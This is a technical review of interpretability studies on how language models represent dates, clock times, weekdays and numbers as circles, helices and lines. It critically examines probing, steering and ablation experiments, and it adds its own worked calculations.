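Multidimensional scaling turns the distances into coordinates, and ridge regression then fits a matrix W that maps the activations onto those coordinates. For the circle, the coordinates are the cosine and sine of the date's angle, up to rotation, so W is a sine-cosine probe. For the line, W is an index probe.

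The score is new. Stress measures how far the distances between projected held-out activations are from the distances d̂ that the shape requires:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σ d̂ᵢⱼ²

The sums run over all pairs of held-out examples. The paper reports −log S, so higher is better. Rotating all the predictions does not change the stress, but shrinking them does. If every angle is right and every radius is 0.5, S is 0.25 and −log S is 1.39.

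### Prompts, models and tests

Each prompt describes three people and ends just before the name of one of them. For example, one prompt has "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", two similar sentences, and then "The first person that took a bus was". The label is the correct person's date. The dates have no year. The clock times run from 00:00 to 23:59, the durations from one day to four years, and the recurring events from daily to once every six years. Another set of prompts refers to events between 1900 and 2000 without giving the year, as in "the day Pius X became Pope".

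Tiblias and colleagues mainly studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and gemma-2-2b-it, and compared them with their base versions and two larger Llama models. They read activations at every layer from three positions: the last token of the date or time, the last token of the prompt, and the answer. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, up to 500 for each model and task.

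The researchers ran ten-fold cross-validation five times. They used a Friedman test to check whether the shapes' average ranks differed more than chance would explain, and a Nemenyi test to compare the shapes in pairs. For most tasks, the top-ranked shape was not clearly better than those ranked second to fourth. The researchers therefore ran 500 bootstrap iterations, each time fitting the probe to a random sample drawn with replacement and testing it on the examples left out.

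These splits hold out prompts, not dates. If 450 training prompts are spread evenly over 365 days, about 71% of the test prompts have a date that also occurs in training, and most of the rest are within a day or two of a training date. The test is therefore much easier than one that leaves December and January out of training altogether.

### Which shape won

These are the bootstrap scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt.

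| Task | Best shape | −log S | Runner-up | −log S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates: who was first? | Circle | 2.27 | Discrete circle | 2.21 |
| Clock times: who was most recent? | Circle | 1.21 | Discrete circle | 1.14 |
| Events of 1900–2000: who is oldest? | Semicircle | 1.99 | Log semicircle | 1.92 |
| Durations: which ends first? | Log line | 2.94 | Log semicircle | 2.35 |
| Recurring events: who does it most often? | Log line | 3.57 | Log semicircle | 2.02 |
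| Dates: who did it in this season? | Clusters | 6.85 | Semicircle | 6.55 |
| Clock times: who did it at this time of day? | Clusters | 6.98 | Circle | 6.94 |

The logarithmic line fit recurring events best, with 79% less stress than the next-best shape. On this line, the step from days to weeks is about as large as the step from months to years. The researchers warn that this may be an artefact, because the labels they chose were spaced roughly logarithmically.

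The circle's lead is much smaller for dates. In the four instruction-tuned models with bootstrap results, the circle's stress was 6% to 20% lower than the next-best shape's. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, it was 2% lower, and the best shape changed from a discrete circle in cross-validation to a circle in the bootstrap. The best shape for clock times in gemma-2-2b-it also changed, from a semicircle in cross-validation to a circle in the bootstrap.

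Tiblias and colleagues say that different shapes often score similarly and that choosing one takes further evidence. Their bootstrap provides less of that evidence than the significance tests suggest, because the 500 resamples draw on the same prompts and are not independent experiments. Taking more resamples would make the standard error arbitrarily small without adding any prompts. For the date circle in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the standard error of about 0.004 implies a spread of about 0.09 across resamples, which is larger than the circle's lead of 0.06. The lead itself may vary less, since all the shapes share each resample.

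The cluster hypothesis scored only 0.46 on dates, but this is not evidence against each date having its own direction. The researchers projected everything into three dimensions, where at most four clusters can be equidistant, so the hypothesis was bound to fail for 365 dates.

Position in the prompt mattered most for clock times. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the times formed a clear circle at their own last token but no recognisable shape at the end of the prompt. Shuffling the labels as a control lowered the circle's score for clock times at the end of the prompt by only 0.07 in Qwen and 0.22 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 2.08 and 0.93 for dates. The circle ranked first among the shapes for clock times at that position, but these small drops make the ranking weak evidence that the times form a circle there.

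### The circle's head start

Shapes also differ in how well they score on activations that contain no information. If the projected points form a random cloud with the same proportions as the target shape, many of the distances will still be about right, because most pairs of points on a circle are a moderate distance apart. With the best choice of scale, −log S is then 1.01 for a circle, 0.75 for a semicircle and 0.55 for a line. The published controls with shuffled labels are often close to these values, at 0.99 for dates on a circle and 0.51 for durations on a logarithmic line in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But the researchers ran the control only for the winning shape in each task, so their comparison does not correct for these differences between shapes.

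The next table compares the published scores for dates with two calculated ones. The second column shows what the scores would be if the dates formed a perfect flat circle and were spread evenly over the year.

| Shape tested | No information (calculated) | Perfect circle (calculated) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.55 | 1.34 | 1.85 | 2.40 | 2.01 |
| Semicircle | 0.75 | 2.07 | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
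| Circle | 1.01 | No limit | 2.27 | 2.86 | 2.61 |

When each shape is compared with its own no-information score, the semicircle gains more than the circle in all three models, although by only 0.03 in Gemma. This correction is rough, and others are reasonable. But a ranking that depends on the correction is weak evidence that the models represent the months as a closed circle.

The line also scores much better than 1.34, the limit for a line on a flat circle. So if the dates were spread evenly, the activations must contain more than a yearly circle. This could be the faster waves found in representations of months, or a straight component that separates January from December. But the dates may not be even, since the right answer to "who was first?" is always the earliest of three dates, and uneven dates would also help the line.

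Answering that question does not require a circle, since January comes before December within a year. If the circle is real, the model may have learned it from word statistics rather than building it for the task. The question about clock times, however, requires the model to compare times across midnight. At 2:58, for example, somebody who watched a film at 23:15 did so more recently than somebody who watched one at 7:15.

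### The same date under a different question

Tiblias and colleagues also kept the same three dates but changed the end of the prompt to ask about seasons or about warm and cold months. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the dates formed a circle at their own tokens. At the end of the prompt, they formed a circle when the question was about order, but separate clusters when it was about season or temperature. Clock times likewise went from a circle to clusters when the question was about morning or evening. The researchers conclude that the model reshapes its representation to suit the task.

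At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The prompt "The only person that mowed the lawn in fall is" already contains the right person's season. The activation at the last token could form perfect seasonal clusters by carrying over the season word, without using the dates. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct chose the right name for only 26% of the season prompts, less than the 33% expected from guessing, yet its clusters scored 8.5. A better test would look for seasonal clusters among the people who were not the correct answer, or keep the 365 dates as labels for both questions.

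The season scores are also weak evidence of order. All the shapes except the discrete circle scored above 6 on seasons, because a linear map can send four well-separated clusters to any four points. With only two labels, warm and cold, the comparison is uninformative. Six shapes received the same score, and the circle received zero, presumably because the labels 0 and 1 are the same point on it. The researchers recommend simpler probes for such cases.

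To test whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used the date, they added random noise to the two dimensions their probe found, at the date's last token in the first layer. The model then answered fewer questions correctly, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the two dimensions matter for the answer, but not that the model stores dates on a circle, since noise would destroy the date just as well if it were stored on a line or an arc.

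### Lines and circles together

If a representation combines several shapes, a contest with one winner is the wrong test. In Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, the object of study is such a mixture, a "generalised helix" for whole numbers. A helix is a circle that also advances along a line, like the thread of a screw. The researchers describe the number a by the terms

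a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with a cosine and a sine for each of four periods, T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They found the three short periods by taking a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, which splits them into waves. They added 100 because it also had a large amplitude and suits a decimal system. The linear term comes from the first principal component, which rises almost steadily from 0 to 99.

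The regression predicts the activation, reduced to 100 principal components, from the nine terms, whereas a probe predicts a quantity from the activation. A probe tests only whether that quantity can be read out, regardless of what else the activation contains. The regression shows how much of the activation the proposed shape accounts for, and researchers can add or remove terms to see what each contributes.

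Kantamneni and Tegmark measured that contribution by its effect on the model's answers. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted activation for the right number, and recorded how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer, as a percentage of the rise from inserting the right number's whole original activation.

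| Task | Circles only | Line and circles | Polynomial | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 82% | 86% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 88% | 95% | 39% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 78% | 83% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 62% | 66% | 62% | 85% |
| a mod 2 | 114% | 113% | 90% | 102% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 65% | 68% | 44% | 71% |

For addition, the circles alone restore 82% of the effect of the whole activation, and the line brings this to 86%. A polynomial with the same number of terms restores 37%. It can bend at most eight times, so it cannot follow a wave that repeats every ten numbers from 0 to 99. The linear term adds nothing for a mod 2, which is reasonable, because whether a number is odd or even does not depend on its size. (The whole activation raised the logit by only about 1 in that task, so the percentages above 100 reflect very small differences.)

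The first nine principal components do better than the helix in division, multiplication and the equation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that numbers may have further structure that the helix misses. But flexibility alone does not explain the helix's fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect on the answers, and splitting the numbers into training and test sets made no meaningful difference.

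### Months that repeat while the date advances

A date such as "March 2019" needs the same treatment, because the months repeat while the year keeps increasing. With t in years, the terms would be t, cos(2πt) and sin(2πt).

Suppose a model represents the 120 months of ten years on a helix with a radius of 1 that rises by 0.3 a year. January 2020 is then closer to January 2021 (0.30) than to February 2020 (0.52). The circular part of the helix accounts for 57% of the variance in the activations, and the linear part accounts for the other 43%. A sine-cosine probe for the month and a linear probe for the date would each have an R² of 1, so neither result alone would show that the representation has both parts.

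Separating the circular part of a helix from the linear part takes several years of data. Within a single year, a sine-cosine pair explains 63% of the variance of a steadily rising line, which matches the index probe's score for months on a perfect circle. The overlap falls to 16% with two years of data and to 0.6% with ten. Tiblias and colleagues left the year out of their dates, so in their data a circle and one turn of a helix differ mainly in the distance between December and January.

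Karkada and colleagues found separately that months form a circle and that historical years form a smooth open curve. For events from 1900 to 2000, a semicircle fit best in all four instruction-tuned models with bootstrap results, but it beat its logarithmic version by only 0.05 to 0.07. Testing whether a model combines the circle and the curve into a helix for full dates would need a joint fit, ideally tested on whole years and whole months that the regression has not seen.

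### Choosing the period

A sine-cosine probe needs a period before it can be fitted, and with the wrong period it can fail to detect a perfect circle. For example, 3:00 and 15:00 are opposite each other on a 24-hour circle, at 45° and 225°, but both are at 90° on a 12-hour circle, as on a clock face.

If a model represents only the position on a 12-hour clock face, its activations for 3:00 and 15:00 are identical. A probe trained on 24-hour targets must give both times the same output although their targets are opposite, so its best prediction is the centre of the circle and R² is zero. R² is also zero when a probe is trained on 12-hour targets and the activations form a perfect 24-hour circle, because cos(2θ) is not a linear function of cos θ and sin θ. A probe's failure at one period therefore doesn't show whether the model represents another period.

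A moderate score at the wrong period can also mislead. Suppose the activations record only whether a time is before or after noon. A 24-hour probe would predict 5:30 for every morning hour and 17:30 for every afternoon hour. Its R² would be 0.41 and its mean angular error 3 hours, half the error of random guessing, even though the activations contain no circle. Checking the errors within each half of the day would reveal the problem.

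The 24-hour and 12-hour periods may both be present, so it makes sense to fit them jointly, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their four periods. For numbers, a Fourier transform can suggest which periods to try, because the numbers pass through many cycles. The seven weekday names pass through only one, so the transform can find the week and its fractions but cannot detect a longer period.

### Reading numbers one digit at a time

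*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) shows most clearly how much the period matters. Levy and Geva had noticed that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers and got the sum wrong, it was usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if one digit had changed. This suggested that the model stores a number digit by digit instead of as a single quantity.

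To test the idea, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, saved the activation at the last token, and randomly chose 1,800 numbers for training and 200 for validation. They fitted a separate sine-cosine probe with a period of 10 for each digit, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. Then they repeated this in other bases. In base 2,000 each number is a single digit, so one circle has to represent all the values.

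| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| 9 | 7% | 11% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The averages leave out the earliest layers, where a model may not yet have combined the tokens of a longer number. Mistral splits numbers into digits, but Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, so splitting into digits cannot alone explain the preference for base 10.

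The probe fails in base 2,000 partly because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart on that circle. An angular error of 1° puts its answer off by five or six, which is marked wrong. Measuring angular error would show whether the probe can still estimate a number's size fairly well. Precision cannot explain the poor results in base 9, where the digits are farther apart than in base 10. The comparison between bases 9, 10 and 11 is the strongest evidence, because the three probes are almost equally flexible and only the base 10 probe works. Base 5 may do well because 5 divides 10. It is also one of the periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J.

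The probes had not seen the validation numbers, but they had seen every digit from 0 to 9 many times in training at the units, tens and hundreds. They could therefore pass this test just as easily if the model represented the digits at each position as ten unordered directions instead of ten points on a circle. Levy and Geva have two other reasons to favour the circle. Averages for the ten possible tens digits form a ring in the first two principal components, and ordinary linear probes were less accurate than circular ones. A stricter test would train the probe without one digit, for example by leaving out every number with a 7 in the tens place, and then check where the probe puts that digit.

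Levy and Geva also reversed a digit's circle inside Llama while it was solving "x + 0 =", which should shift that digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325. The answer was exactly as intended in 10% to 15% of cases and close to it in about half. A similar intervention along a single line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles clearly affect the answer, but Levy and Geva accept that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

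### Learning the shape from the activations

All these methods can find only the shapes and periods that researchers think to try. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposes a "Manifold Probe" that learns which functions of the label can be predicted linearly from the activations, and then learns the directions that encode them. An ordinary probe starts instead with a fixed target, such as the year or the cosine of an hour's angle.

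For example, if the hours lie on a flat 24-hour circle, the method should find the cosine and sine of the 24-hour angle and their weighted sums. For a clock face, it should find the same functions of the 12-hour angle. For dates on a helix, it should also find a linear function of the date. The researcher would not have to choose among these shapes beforehand.

Modell applied the probe to time and space in Llama 2 7B and found an interpretable set of functions for each. Moving activations along the curve for time influenced the release years the model gave for famous songs, films and books. The method is therefore a natural one to try next on full dates, where the right mixture of line and circle is unknown.

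The probe would be less useful for the seven weekdays. If their averages are linearly independent, it would find a six-dimensional space of functions, with no basis for preferring the circle unless the test included days left out of training.

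## Whether positions between two weekdays mean anything

A sine-cosine probe can output any angle, including 25.7°, which is halfway between Monday and Tuesday. If the weekday ring represents continuous time, that angle could mean midnight. It could also mean "Monday or Tuesday", or nothing. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for a continuous ring in 2024, and a steering study added more in May 2026. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues challenged both results and argued that the ring is seven separate states in calendar order.

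As before, the worked examples are original calculations unless a source is named.

### The case for a continuous ring

The first plots by Engels and colleagues showed the days at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To look for intermediate positions, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer 30 activations onto the first two principal components of the activations for the days. The "very early" phrase for each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" phrase lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They showed this only in plots, used no control phrases, and did not test whether the shifts affect the model's output.

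In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested how positions between weekdays affect a model's output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and saved the layer 28 activation at the last token, just before the model answers. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 successive points along the curve from one day to another, and recorded the probability of each day as the next word.

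When the model was steered along a curved route from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved steadily to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line between two days, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The researchers also fitted a curve through the model's average answers without steering. The steered answers strayed from that curve by a total of 0.34 on the curved route and 0.93 on the straight one. Wurgaft, Rager and Kowal point out, in a summary for the AI company Goodfire, that a path through activation space could just as well have produced messy, unrelated changes in the output.

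These results favour the curve over the straight line, but they are weaker evidence about the gap between neighbouring days. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, while the midpoint from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 away, almost on the circle. The two routes therefore differ most when the curve passes through other real weekdays. The curve of answers is also interpolated between seven averages, so a steered answer can lie close to it even if no ordinary question produces such an answer.

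Nor does a smooth change in probability require a continuous representation. Later layers could again be comparing the activation with seven stored directions. Suppose that, for an activation at angle θ, they give the day at angle θ_k a probability proportional to

exp(10 cos(θ − θ_k))

At Monday's angle, the probability of Monday is 96%. A quarter of the way to Tuesday, the probabilities are 87% for Monday and 13% for Tuesday, and halfway they are 50% each. The output changes smoothly, but the halfway point means "Monday or Tuesday" rather than the midnight between them.

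### Clock times barely move the angle

Gupta and colleagues repeated the early-late test with explicit clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts had the form "It was {time} on {day}.", with 22 different hours and all seven days. They read the activation at the weekday, which comes after the time.

If the ring worked as a continuous clock, a full day would span the step between neighbouring days, about 51°, and midnight would be about 26° from noon. As expected, early hours shifted the angle towards the previous day and late hours shifted it towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, far less than the 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the angle by similar amounts.

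The activations did contain the time of day, but mostly in another direction. The first principal component tracked the hour, and the second and third contained the weekday ring. The average activations varied from hour to hour, and 99.8% of that variation lay outside the plane of the ring.

A small shift could still matter if the model used it, so the researchers tested whether it did. They took sentences that stop just before a time, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the hour the model predicted next by adding up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a clock time and taking the circular mean over 24 hours. They then pushed the activation at the weekday in three directions, always by the same distance.

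| Direction of the push | Change in the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to a neighbouring day | Less than 0.02 hours |
| A random direction off the ring | Less than 0.03 hours |
| From "late" to "early", off the ring | 1.8 hours earlier |
| From "early" to "late", off the ring | 1.1 hours later |

The researchers found the early-late direction by subtracting the average activation for early phrases from the average for late ones, then removing the part that pointed along the ring. Pushing the activation in this direction changed the prediction, which shows that the model uses information about the time at this token and that a push of this size is large enough to have an effect. Even so, moving halfway to the next day, which would be worth 12 hours on a continuous clock, changed the prediction by only about a minute.

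This is strong evidence against reading the angle as a time of day, but positions between two weekdays could still represent something else.

### Steps at an early layer, smooth changes at a late one

To test the smooth steering result, Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2 and steered the activation at the weekday in ordinary sentences. As they moved around the curve at a constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays.

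They found the same contrast on the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the starting day named in the question at layer 2 produced steps, while steering the answer the model was about to give at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The two experiments therefore differ in both the layer and what is steered. Few layers remain after layer 28, so the activation there turns almost directly into probabilities, whereas the many layers after layer 2 can amplify some differences and suppress others. Both results can therefore be correct, and neither shows that the model treats the starting day as a continuous quantity.

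The researchers also measured how sensitive the model is to small changes at different positions, using the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each number in a later activation changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. Earlier work found that activations from ordinary inputs tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect, so if the gaps between weekdays are unnatural positions for the model, sensitivity should be higher there.

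In Llama, sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays. These low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes, which gave the paper its title. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

| Model | Changes along the ring | All directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
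| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large for changes along the ring, at least in Llama and Mistral, but any mechanism that sorts positions into seven days would be most sensitive to such changes near the borders between days. The combined measure is a better test of whether the gaps are unnatural, and it shows a difference of only 12% in Llama and close to none in GPT-2 XL.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, and that its causes are poorly understood. The scores for the weekday names contribute to the pattern, although the seven peaks remained when the researchers excluded those names from the output. The positions between days come from an interpolated curve, and a different curve could pass through less sensitive regions. The study covers a single concept with seven values, and a concept that varies continuously,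 such as colour, might give a different result.

### Uncertainty shortens the radius

If the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday meant "Monday or Tuesday", sentences that don't settle which day it is should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from "always" for one day and "never" for the other, through "sometimes" for both, to the reverse. They read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

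As the wording became more balanced between two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. When the wording favoured neither day, the average radius was 21% to 27% smaller than for sentences with a definite day. For pairs two days apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43, where 1 is the radius of the ring. The activations' angles stayed about 0.2 days from the nearest weekday's angle. When the wording favoured the other day in the pair, 76% to 95% of the activations lined up with that day's angle.

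Averaging can hide this pattern. Suppose that, for an even split between Monday and Wednesday, half the activations lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, all at a radius of 0.43. Their average lies at Tuesday's angle, at a radius of 0.27, even though no sentence mentions Tuesday and no activation is near it. The researchers avoided this by analysing the two groups separately.

Five other sets of wordings, including percentages and odds, gave the same result for weekdays two or three days apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly. The evidence is therefore weakest for positions between two adjacent days, which matter most here.

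An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues also separates uncertainty from the angle. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday, and its answers became less certain as the number grew. The questions for each number of days formed their own ring, and together the rings resembled a curved cylinder. Steering around any ring still moved the answer through the days in order, but the probabilities were more spread out on the rings for larger numbers.

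### Context moves all seven days together

Activations from ordinary text can still fall between the days. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, each excerpt 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and projected the activations from the rest onto it. The activations for each day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 ring radii from their average. Since neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, many activations lay between them.

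Such scatter could mean that the text before the weekday moves that day around the ring, or that it shifts the whole ring sideways, which changes the measured angles even though each day keeps its place on the ring. Suppose the days lie on a perfect circle and one context shifts all seven points by 0.65 radii, in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday. The angles and radii measured from the old centre would be as follows.

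| Day | Apparent shift (days) | Apparent radius |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.64 | 1.19 |
| Tuesday | +0.29 | 1.56 |
| Wednesday | −0.10 | 1.64 |
| Thursday | −0.48 | 1.41 |
| Friday | −0.76 | 0.93 |
| Saturday | −0.42 | 0.39 |
| Sunday | +0.77 | 0.64 |

The positions for Monday, Friday and Sunday would round to the wrong day. A rotation of the ring would move all the days in the same direction, but Monday seems to be late and Friday early. With only one day per sentence, a researcher could not tell the two explanations apart.

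Matched prompts solve this problem. For each excerpt, the researchers made seven versions that differed only in the final weekday. The activation for day d in context c can be written as

x = a_c + v_d + e_cd

where a_c is the shift that the context gives to every day, v_d is the day's own position, and e_cd is whatever is specific to that combination. The average over the seven versions contains a_c in full, so subtracting it from each version removes the shared shift, however large it is. A rotation would survive the subtraction, because it moves each day in a different direction.

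After this correction, the activations formed seven distinct clusters, and the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii. Subtracting the average of seven versions also removes a seventh of each version's own noise, but that alone would lower the scatter only to about 0.60. Most of the original scatter must therefore have come from the shared shift, and the text did not systematically move days into the gaps.

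A researcher can apply the same correction to a probe by creating the seven versions of each sentence, subtracting their average activation, and fitting and testing the probe on the differences. The sentence must contain a weekday that can be swapped, so the correction suits a probe at the weekday's own token better than one that reads an answer the model has not yet given. In a leave-one-value-out test, the average, like any other centring, should use only the training days. The correction also removes any information that all seven versions share, such as a time of day mentioned earlier in the sentence.

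### Fractional days and radii in probe results

If a probe places Monday a quarter of a day late, the error measures how precisely the probe locates the day and should not be read as six hours. Even the largest shift that a clock time produced in Llama, 6.3°, would translate to only about three hours, and a phrase about the weather can produce a shift of the same size. A researcher who wants the time of day should train a separate probe on the hour, which can use the directions outside the weekday plane.

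The radius deserves attention as well as the angle. In the experiments with "usually" and "sometimes", the change in radius was the main sign that the sentence left the day open. A probe that outputs only the angle or the nearest day would discard that information.

But context can also shorten the radius, as ridge penalties and noise do. In the example of the shifted ring, Saturday's radius falls to 0.39 although the day is clear. Gupta and colleagues also found that the ring in natural text shrinks to roughly a tenth of its size at tokens after the weekday. It is therefore best to compare radii at the same layer and token, with the same probe, between sentences that differ only in how definitely they indicate a day.

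## Date and month arithmetic: readable angles the computation may not use

When Engels and colleagues wrote a new weekday onto the circle in Mistral 7B, the model favoured the answer that matched it. By contrast, two studies from May 2026 report angles that a probe can read but that the model's calculation may not use. One is about counting the days between two dates, and the other is about adding months. The worked examples are original calculations unless a source is named.

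### Removing a date that the probe can read

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) asked language models questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" (the answer is 99). Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered about 42% of such questions correctly.

A sine-cosine ridge probe for the day of the year, fitted on sentences built from ten templates and all 365 dates, reached an R² of 0.996. If all the remaining error were a constant angular offset, that offset would be 3.6°, or 3.7 days.

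They then removed the probe's two directions from the activation. If the rows of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the ablation replaces an activation x with

x − UᵀUx

The ablation sets the activation's component in the subspace to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. At layer 1, where the probe had an R² of 0.981, it reduced accuracy from 39.5% to 38.9%.

For comparison, they looked for a subspace that the model cannot do without, using a method they call distributed alignment search (DAS). In its usual form, DAS learns a subspace by swapping. For example, researchers take the activation for "six months after October" and copy its component in the subspace into the activation for "two months after April". They adjust the subspace until the model answers December, which is two months after October. Fadnavis and colleagues removed the subspace instead of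 swapping it, and adjusted its directions over 400 steps to make the right answer as unlikely as possible. (The paper describes the training as minimising the model's error, which would find harmless directions. But the loss values it reports are negative, so the sign must have been reversed.)

Removing the four directions found this way lowered Gemma's accuracy from 42% to 0%, while removing four random directions lowered it by 0.04 points on average. The same training on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B found four directions whose removal lowered accuracy from 44–51% to 0–6%.

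### The angle between two subspaces

Fadnavis and colleagues compared the two subspaces by measuring the principal angles between them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of U_P U_Mᵀ, where U_P spans the probe's subspace and U_M spans the damaging one. The average angle is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for perpendicular ones.

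In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random subspaces are almost perpendicular. For two random subspaces of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines average k/d, so the typical angle is about

arccos √(k/d)

For k = 2 and d = 2,304, the width of Gemma 2 2B, this gives 88.3° for random subspaces, the same as the measured angle. For k = 4, it gives 87.6°, and the measured angle was 87.9°. The researchers conclude that the probe's directions are no closer to the model's calculation than random directions.

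They also give a reason to expect this. The weights of a least-squares probe depend on how the activations vary and how they correlate with the date, while the most damaging directions depend on how sensitive the model's output is to changes in the activation. These are different properties, and ordinary training doesn't force them to match.

### An untrained network gets an R² of 0.956

The probe's high score is less impressive than it looks. Fadnavis and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to published versions of Pythia 1.4B from different stages of training, and its R² was already 0.956 before training began, when all the weights were random.

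The table also gives the constant angular error that would produce each score, and the score a probe would get from the month alone.

| Activations | Probe R² | Equivalent constant error (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, untrained | 0.956 | 12.2 |
| Month known, day unknown (calculated) | 0.977 | 8.7 |
| Pythia after 512 steps | 0.983 | 7.6 |
| Pythia after 1,000 steps | 0.995 | 4.1 |
| Pythia after 143,000 steps | 0.998 | 2.6 |

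The untrained network does so well because its input contains the date. Each token starts as its own random vector, and the random layers mix these vectors without giving different dates the same representation. The twelve month names therefore have nearly independent directions, and a linear probe can map each one to a position on the circle, just as it can for seven weekdays with unrelated vectors.

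The month alone gives an R² of 0.977, because every date is within about half a month of the middle of its month. If the activation represents the day separately from the month, the day adds nothing. A later day raises the sine of the date's angle from October to March and lowers it from April to September, so the effects cancel over the year. The same happens with the cosine, but the year splits at different months. A linear probe can therefore score above 0.977 only if the activation combines the month and the day. The probe that the researchers removed from Gemma, with an R² of 0.981, barely exceeds that score. It accounts for about 16% of the variance that the month leaves unexplained, compared with 82% for the probe that reached 0.996.

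The test was also easy because the researchers used five-fold cross-validation and divided each month among the folds, so a probe tested on 15 March had usually seen dates like 14 and 16 March in training. Holding out whole months would be a harder test, like the leave-one-value-out tests for weekdays. In an untrained network with random month vectors, a probe trained on the other months would have no information for placing May between April and June.

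An untrained-network baseline complements Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by measuring how much of a probe's score comes from training the network. It keeps the real labels and replaces the trained network with an untrained one. A control task on dates could instead shuffle the twelve months but keep the days within each month in order. If the month vectors are independent, a probe could also reach an R² of up to 0.977 on this shuffled calendar. Neither method tests whether the model uses the date.

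Fadnavis and colleagues say that the probe's R² barely moves during training, but the small change is a real improvement. The unexplained share of the variance fell from 4.4% (an R² of 0.956) to 0.2%, and the equivalent error fell from 12 days to less than 3. A second measure, which does not involve fitting a probe, is how much of the pattern of similarity between activations for different dates follows a single yearly wave. That share rose from 0.2% to 6.3%, compared with 1.2% for a randomised control. Training therefore taught Pythia something about the order of dates, although an R² of 0.956 on its own would not be evidence of that.

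In Gemma, a topological test found no significant ring in the raw activations but a clear one in the probe's two outputs. The ring in the outputs adds little evidence, because any probe that fits sine and cosine targets this well will produce one.

### Does Gemma ignore the angle?

The ablation supports only the narrow conclusion that, at layer 1, Gemma does not need the two directions this probe reads. The ablation may not have removed the model's readable representation of the date, so it does not establish the broader claim that the model's calculation does not use that representation.

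As the earlier example with the duration in weekday prompts showed, a probe can read a quantity perfectly without pointing in the direction where most of it is stored. Let s be the sine of the date and u an unrelated quantity with the same variance, such as an effect of the wording. Suppose two numbers in the activation are

x₁ = 3s + 3u and x₂ = u

The probe can recover s exactly as x₁/3 − x₂. Removing that direction leaves x₁ = 2.7s + 3u, which keeps 90% of the original signal. If a later layer reads only x₁, the date accounts for half the variance of its input before the ablation and 45% afterwards. The ablation would therefore hardly affect the model, even though the model uses the date.

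The paper's measurements fit this possibility. The probe's two directions contained 1.6% of the activation's length, while two random directions would be expected to contain about 2.9%. The damaging subspace contained 19%. The activations seem to be unusually small in the probe's directions, so removing those directions changed very little.

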